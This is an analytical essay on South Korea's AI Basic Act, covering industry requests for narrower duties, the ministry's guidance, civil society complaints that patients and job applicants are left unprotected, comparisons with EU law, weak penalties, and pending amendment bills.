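The federation asked for drug-research examples and for the ministry to issue two overdue notices, one on high-impact operators' duties and one on the safety of high-performance AI. These requests would only make the rules clearer. CCIA wanted an answer within about 15 days for AI that is clearly not high-impact, because confirmation could take up to 60 days, or 90 if the company asked the ministry to reconsider. BSA asked the ministry to apply the duties to AI systems and not to the general models underneath them. This would mostly confirm existing law, since Article 2(4) already defines high-impact AI as a system.

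Another CCIA proposal would have narrowed the category by having the ministry consider whether a company provided its AI "with the intent" that people use it in a listed area. Under the Act, what matters is where people actually use it. An intent test would protect the developer of the writing assistant, but it would also let a company escape the duties by marketing an applicant-ranking tool as general-purpose software. CCIA's proposed safe harbour is easier to defend. It would protect a company that reasonably judged its AI not to be high-impact and launched it while waiting for the ministry's answer.

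The federation would replace public posting with a duty on developers to give deploying operators the information they need. It says much of what operators have to post about their measures is core technical information, so they can disclose little of it. Deploying operators also struggle to get information from developers, who only have to "endeavour" to supply it. CCIA also wanted to remove or narrow the posting requirement, arguing that the Act itself doesn't mention it. The federation's version would benefit deploying operators, but patients and job applicants could no longer look up the measures themselves.

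Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar (2025) argued in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, that Articles 33 to 35 create paperwork without real accountability. They wanted each ministry to set measurable performance targets for AI in its sector instead, with the national standards institute designing the tests. This could work well for diagnostic software, where testers can count missed tumours, but it would be harder for hiring, where people disagree about what a good result is.

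ITIF would also narrow the definition of an AI system to machine learning based on parameters that the provider or user doesn't know. One of its concerns was that the current definition could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. If the Assembly adopted this definition, a bank that refused loans using a simple statistical scorecard could fall outside the Act, even though the refusal would matter just as much to the applicant.

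BSA's top request was to suspend Articles 31 to 36 entirely. It argued that if only fines were paused, companies would still face investigations and orders. The ministry has since held back investigations as well as fines, which meets much of this objection. CCIA had asked for enforcement to be delayed by at least six months and preferably a year, so the grace period gave it roughly what it wanted.

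### The ministry's replies

The ministry has mostly responded with guidance. BSA welcomed the detail in the September 2025 drafts on the definition and scope of high-impact AI. The guideline on operators' duties also addresses some complaints about cost by letting companies assign risk management to existing staff and cite documents they already have. It includes a completed example for hiring.

In January 2026 a ministry spokesperson said the ministry would keep looking for ways to minimise the burden on industry and might extend the grace period if conditions at home and abroad warranted it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It is unclear whether the revised guidelines due in 2027 will deal with insurance or investment.

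Staffing may limit how much help companies get. All eight employees working on high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency, the public body responsible for the guideline on identifying such AI, also had other duties, according to Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. This emerged at a National Assembly audit in October 2026, where the agency's head said he would consider adding staff.

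Law professor Seon Ji-won wants the criteria set in binding law, not just guidance. He told Cho that the criteria determine whether the duties apply, and that people with different points of view can disagree about what counts as a "significant effect". Binding criteria would reduce the risk that a company carefully follows the guidelines but a court reads the Act differently.

The ministry can settle the case of preclinical drug research without amending the Act, by adding an example to its guidelines. The government could also add insurance pricing or personnel management to the list by decree, using item (k). But neither step would make a company an operator if the Act's definition excludes it. If the reading that worries Kang is correct, only the Assembly can bring the bank's in-house AI under the Act.

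## Patients, job applicants and workers: the civil society complaint that the law protects too few people

A bank that builds its own loan-screening AI may fall outside the Act because of how the Assembly defined an operator. The ministry's guidelines also exclude hospitals and employers that buy their AI, by classing them as users. Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, calls this the Act's biggest problem. In *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview on the rights of affected persons, she argues that it lets organisations make decisions about patients and job applicants without having to explain those decisions.

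### The patient and the applicant

In the typical supply chain Chang describes, a global company such as Microsoft develops a general-purpose model, a Korean company such as KT adapts it for the local market, and a hospital buys the result. KT has duties under the Act, but the hospital has none. Chang says the ministry reasons that a user has merely taken a technology and used it.

A small clinic can't inspect or retrain its diagnostic software, so the supplier is better placed to manage the technical risks. But the clinic, not the supplier, decides which scans go through the software, how far its doctors rely on the output and what they tell patients.

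The supplier gives advance notice to the hospital, and its user protection plan covers the hospital too. The patient has only the principle in Article 3(2) that affected persons should be able to get an explanation. Chang still considers it a gain that civil society groups got the term "affected person" into the Act. But in another interview, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, she points out that the Act doesn't set out how to obtain an explanation or challenge a decision. She also says that a patient harmed by a misdiagnosis can't demand an explanation from the hospital. That is true under the AI Basic Act, but the doctor's ordinary duties to the patient still apply.

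Job applicants can get even less of an explanation. Chang says that public institutions, when asked why an AI hiring tool rejected someone, answer only that they bought the tool from another company and that it gave the applicant a B. *"내가 떨어진 이유가 AI 때문?"* (Moon Geun-young, 2026) cites a labour ministry survey in which 21.7% of 396 large companies used AI in hiring. Moon, who chairs the Green Party's science and technology committee, adds that the law on hiring procedures doesn't require employers to tell applicants when they use AI. A rejected applicant may therefore not know to ask about it.

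Since the guidelines aren't binding, a court could still decide that the hospital is a deploying operator. The patient would then be a user, and the hospital would have to give them advance notice. CCIA, the US trade group, asked for a similar definition for its own reasons. It wanted "user" to mean whoever ultimately receives the finished product or service, not a company that builds AI into its own services.

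Employers are a harder case, because a company that screens job applicants isn't offering them a product or service. A new interpretation of the Act might help patients, but protecting applicants would probably require an amendment.

Chang contrasts this with the EU AI Act, under which, she says, organisations that use AI must explain themselves to patients and keep documents for regulators. Her comparison works better for the job applicant than for the patient. Article 86 of the EU law gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk system to make a significant decision about them, but only for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so Article 86 generally doesn't cover it. The EU has also postponed until December 2027 most duties on employers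 that use hiring AI.

### When a person makes the final decision

In the ministry's two-stage test, real human intervention is one factor that counts against high-impact status. This could affect AI used in diagnosis and hiring, where a doctor or manager normally signs the decision. Chang doesn't discuss that factor directly, but she criticises a stricter version of it in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

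The GDPR's main rule on automated decisions applies only to fully automated ones, so a company could avoid it by involving a person even slightly. Chang gives the example of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, who sued over how algorithms scored them and assigned them work. The rule covered Ola's fully automated decisions, but for decisions that involved a person, she says, the drivers had to rely on a weaker provision that didn't require an explanation. The EU's later directive on platform work dropped the word "fully".

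Her criticism applies to South Korea's own Personal Information Protection Act, whose right to refuse a decision or have it explained also covers only fully automated decisions. The ministry's test is less vulnerable to it because the result depends on how much the person actually does. A doctor who opens only the scans that the software flags may never see a tumour that it misses, so the doctor's signature on the diagnosis should count as little human involvement.

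### A wider list and banned uses

Civil society groups had asked for a wider definition well before the ministry drafted the decree. MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025) reported on 2 April that a group of organisations had made a joint submission asking the ministry to expand the scope of high-impact AI, add safeguards and include people they recommended in the drafting. On 30 April, ahead of the presidential election, 30 human rights, labour, media, environmental and consumer groups presented their policy demands in *시민사회, 21대 대통령선거 디지털·AI 시대 민주주의 정책 요구* (2025). They complained that most candidates' AI policies stressed the benefits and the growth of the industry, and asked for policy that gave the risks equal attention.

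The November 2025 draft added no areas to the list. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*, illustrated the effect with Hyundai Steel, which sent robotic patrol dogs into its Dangjin plant that August. Critics called the robots tools for monitoring workers, but the robots were unlikely to count as high-impact AI. According to Lee, the draft decree and guidelines generally left out surveillance technology that did not directly harm life or physical safety.

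If the ministry applies that exclusion strictly, it is hard to reconcile with Article 2(4), which protects basic rights as well as life and safety. But the robot dogs would probably fail the first stage of the test, because workplace surveillance isn't one of the ten areas. They might qualify if the company used the footage to evaluate individual workers, since item (g) covers judgments that significantly affect people's rights and obligations.

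Some groups want the government to ban certain uses outright. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, told Lee that the EU bans facial recognition in public spaces, AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, whereas the Korean Act bans nothing. He is right about the Korean Act but overstates the scope of the EU bans. The ban on facial recognition covers real-time identification by law enforcement and has exceptions, and employers and schools can still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The EU also bans social scoring. Kim Ki-tae and Shin Young-kyu of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs single out that ban as important for social security in *유럽연합 인공지능법이 한국 사회보장에 주는 함의* (2025).

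The National Human Rights Commission gave its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December 2025. Eight days later, 15 Korean civil society organisations issued *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. The organisations included the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network, Minbyun's digital information committee, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Consumers Union of Korea and two trade unions.

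By their account, the Commission objected that the draft didn't specify high-impact areas even though the Act had delegated that power to the government. It wanted the decree to cover at least the AI that other countries ban as a threat to human dignity, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. This request was more modest than Oh's. The government could have met it by adding areas under item (k), without going back to the Assembly, but item (k) gives it no power to ban anything. The final decree added no areas, so the government accepted neither request.

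The Commission also wanted the law to require operators to protect job applicants, patients and loan applicants. This would have helped these groups without classifying hospitals and employers as operators, for example by requiring a supplier to plan for harm to patients as well as to its customers.

The Act does not cover AI used solely for defence or national security. The draft let the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the national police decide which AI this was. The Commission considered that power too broad and wanted the National AI Strategy Committee to review their decisions. Biometric analysis for criminal investigations is one of the ten listed areas, but the head of the national police could take such a system out of the Act entirely by labelling it national security AI.

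### Impact assessments and remedies

Under Article 35, operators need only "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights. Civil society groups had pressed for human rights impact assessments since the previous Assembly. Chang welcomes the provision but says such assessments work only if affected people take part and the company responds to the findings. By that standard, a recruitment-tool supplier would have to hear from job applicants as well as the employers who buy its product.

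Chang also criticises which rights the assessments cover. The ministry's draft rules mainly covered privacy, other civil liberties and discrimination, and did not mention social rights such as the rights to health or fair working conditions. She suspects the ministry doesn't know social rights well because other ministries handle them. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, she says the ministry did not consult the Human Rights Commission on the assessments, and that the ministry and its agencies review them internally.

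According to the 15 organisations, the Commission asked that companies verify a system's intended purpose and assess it again before any significant functional change, and that public bodies be able to request the assessment documents. It also asked that companies keep their records for ten years instead of five. The longer period would help people who learn of harm late, such as a patient whose missed tumour is discovered after six years.

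Making assessments compulsory would go further than EU law in some cases. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights assessment mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Private employers that use AI for hiring usually don't have to do one.

An assessment comes before any harm. Once harm has occurred, the affected person has to prove what happened, and Chang argues that it is very difficult to prove an AI system caused an injury. She wants people to have the right to know when an organisation uses AI on them, to hear and contest the reasons for a result, and to refuse. She concedes that it's unclear how an individual's right to refuse would work in systems that process large numbers of people.

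South Korea's Ministry of Justice planned to use AI at airports to recognise travellers' faces and track "abnormal" behaviour. Campaigners stopped the project, but contractors had already trained systems on about 170 million immigration records, according to Chang's Böll Foundation interview. The state refused to confirm whether the records included data on the people who filed a constitutional complaint, which made it hard for them to show that they were victims. In 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint because the project had already ended.

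Chang doesn't expect the AI Basic Act to solve this, partly because the ministry's main job is to promote technology. She prefers separate laws for fields such as health care and employment, under the ministries responsible for them. Her model is the EU's directive on platform work, which gives workers' representatives a right to information about algorithms, so that a worker doesn't have to challenge the company alone.

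Chang's institute also belongs to AI Civil Action, a coalition formed in March 2026 by digital rights, women's, environmental and other organisations. The coalition wants the government to treat AI as a social policy issue and give citizens, workers and the social ministries more say.

### Whether the penalties are too weak

The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won. The EU's maximum for breaching high-risk or transparency duties is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, 3% is 30 billion won, or 1,000 times the Korean maximum. The same company could be fined 7% of its turnover, or 70 billion won, for a practice the EU bans.

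The gap is much smaller for start-ups. The EU caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of its two limits, so a company with a turnover of 1 billion won would face at most 30 million won for a high-risk breach, the same as in South Korea. The Korean maximum is therefore weakest against large companies, which have the most customers and the most money to comply.

The minister can also order an operator to stop or correct a violation, and withdrawing a hiring tool could cost its supplier far more than the maximum fine of 30 million won. But the fine for ignoring the order is also capped at that amount, so a large supplier might find it cheaper to pay. The ministry also can't use these orders against the hospital or the employer as long as it classes them as users.

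Data protection law is a more serious threat, because the regulator can set fines as a share of turnover. Kyoungsic Min, writing for the IAPP, calls it the only Korean regulation strong enough to deal with AI. A well-known case is Iruda, a chatbot that the start-up Scatter Lab launched in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It had about 750,000 users within two weeks, but Scatter Lab suspended it after about 20 days, following complaints about hate speech and the use of private messages to train it. The data protection regulator fined the company in April 2021, and in August 2025 a court ordered it to compensate people whose data it had used.

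Reputational pressure worked fastest in that case, but Iruda's users could see its offensive replies, while a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. Data protection law doesn't cover every harm either, because a hospital can handle a patient's data lawfully and still rely on a bad diagnosis. The civil society groups are right that the penalties are weak for large companies, but higher fines would do little for patients and applicants unless someone had a legal duty to them.

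South Korea's broadcasting and media regulator is planning a separate law to protect users of AI services, and it could include fines linked to turnover. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽*, reports that the proposals discussed on 30 November mainly concern generative AI, chatbots and AI agents. At the same event, the lawyer Kim Ha-na called for class actions and for companies to bear the burden of proof when AI harms a user. The burden-of-proof proposal resembles what Chang wants for affected persons, but the law as outlined is for people who use AI services themselves.

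### The Jeon and Cha bills

Jeon Jong-deok's bill from summer 2026 would expand the definition of high-impact AI to include AI that significantly affects decisions about job placement, task allocation and personnel management. According to An, the bill covers both employees and people who provide labour without being employees, so it could include delivery riders whose work an app assigns. Its sponsors are concerned about job security, working conditions and excessive control of workers.

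Under the bill, software that allocates shifts would clearly be used in a listed area, but it would still need to have a significant effect to count as high-impact. The bill would not make an employer that buys the software an operator. The supplier would have to manage the risks and notify the employer, but workers would gain no right to be notified directly. The bill would not clearly cover the robot dogs at Hyundai Steel unless their recordings fed into personnel decisions.

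An counted nine recent amendment bills, including Jeon's. In early August, two were at the public notice stage and seven were before the Assembly's science and ICT committee. An does not specify which stage Jeon's bill had reached, but it does not appear to have passed the committee since.

On 2 September 2026, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 other members introduced a bill to create a separate law on public services and citizens' rights in an AI society (Kim Mi-jung, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*). It would give everyone the right to have an AI decision explained, to object to it and have it reviewed, and to seek a remedy. A new subcommittee would investigate violations of these rights and could order corrections.

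Cha's bill would give affected persons much of what Chang says they lack, including somewhere to complain. A patient whose public hospital used AI to decide the order of admissions could ask for the reasons and a review, even if the hospital was only a user under the AI Basic Act. The bill covers employment and finance as well as health care, education and welfare, but it focuses on public services and may not reach a private company that buys a recruitment tool. The bill appears to be still pending.
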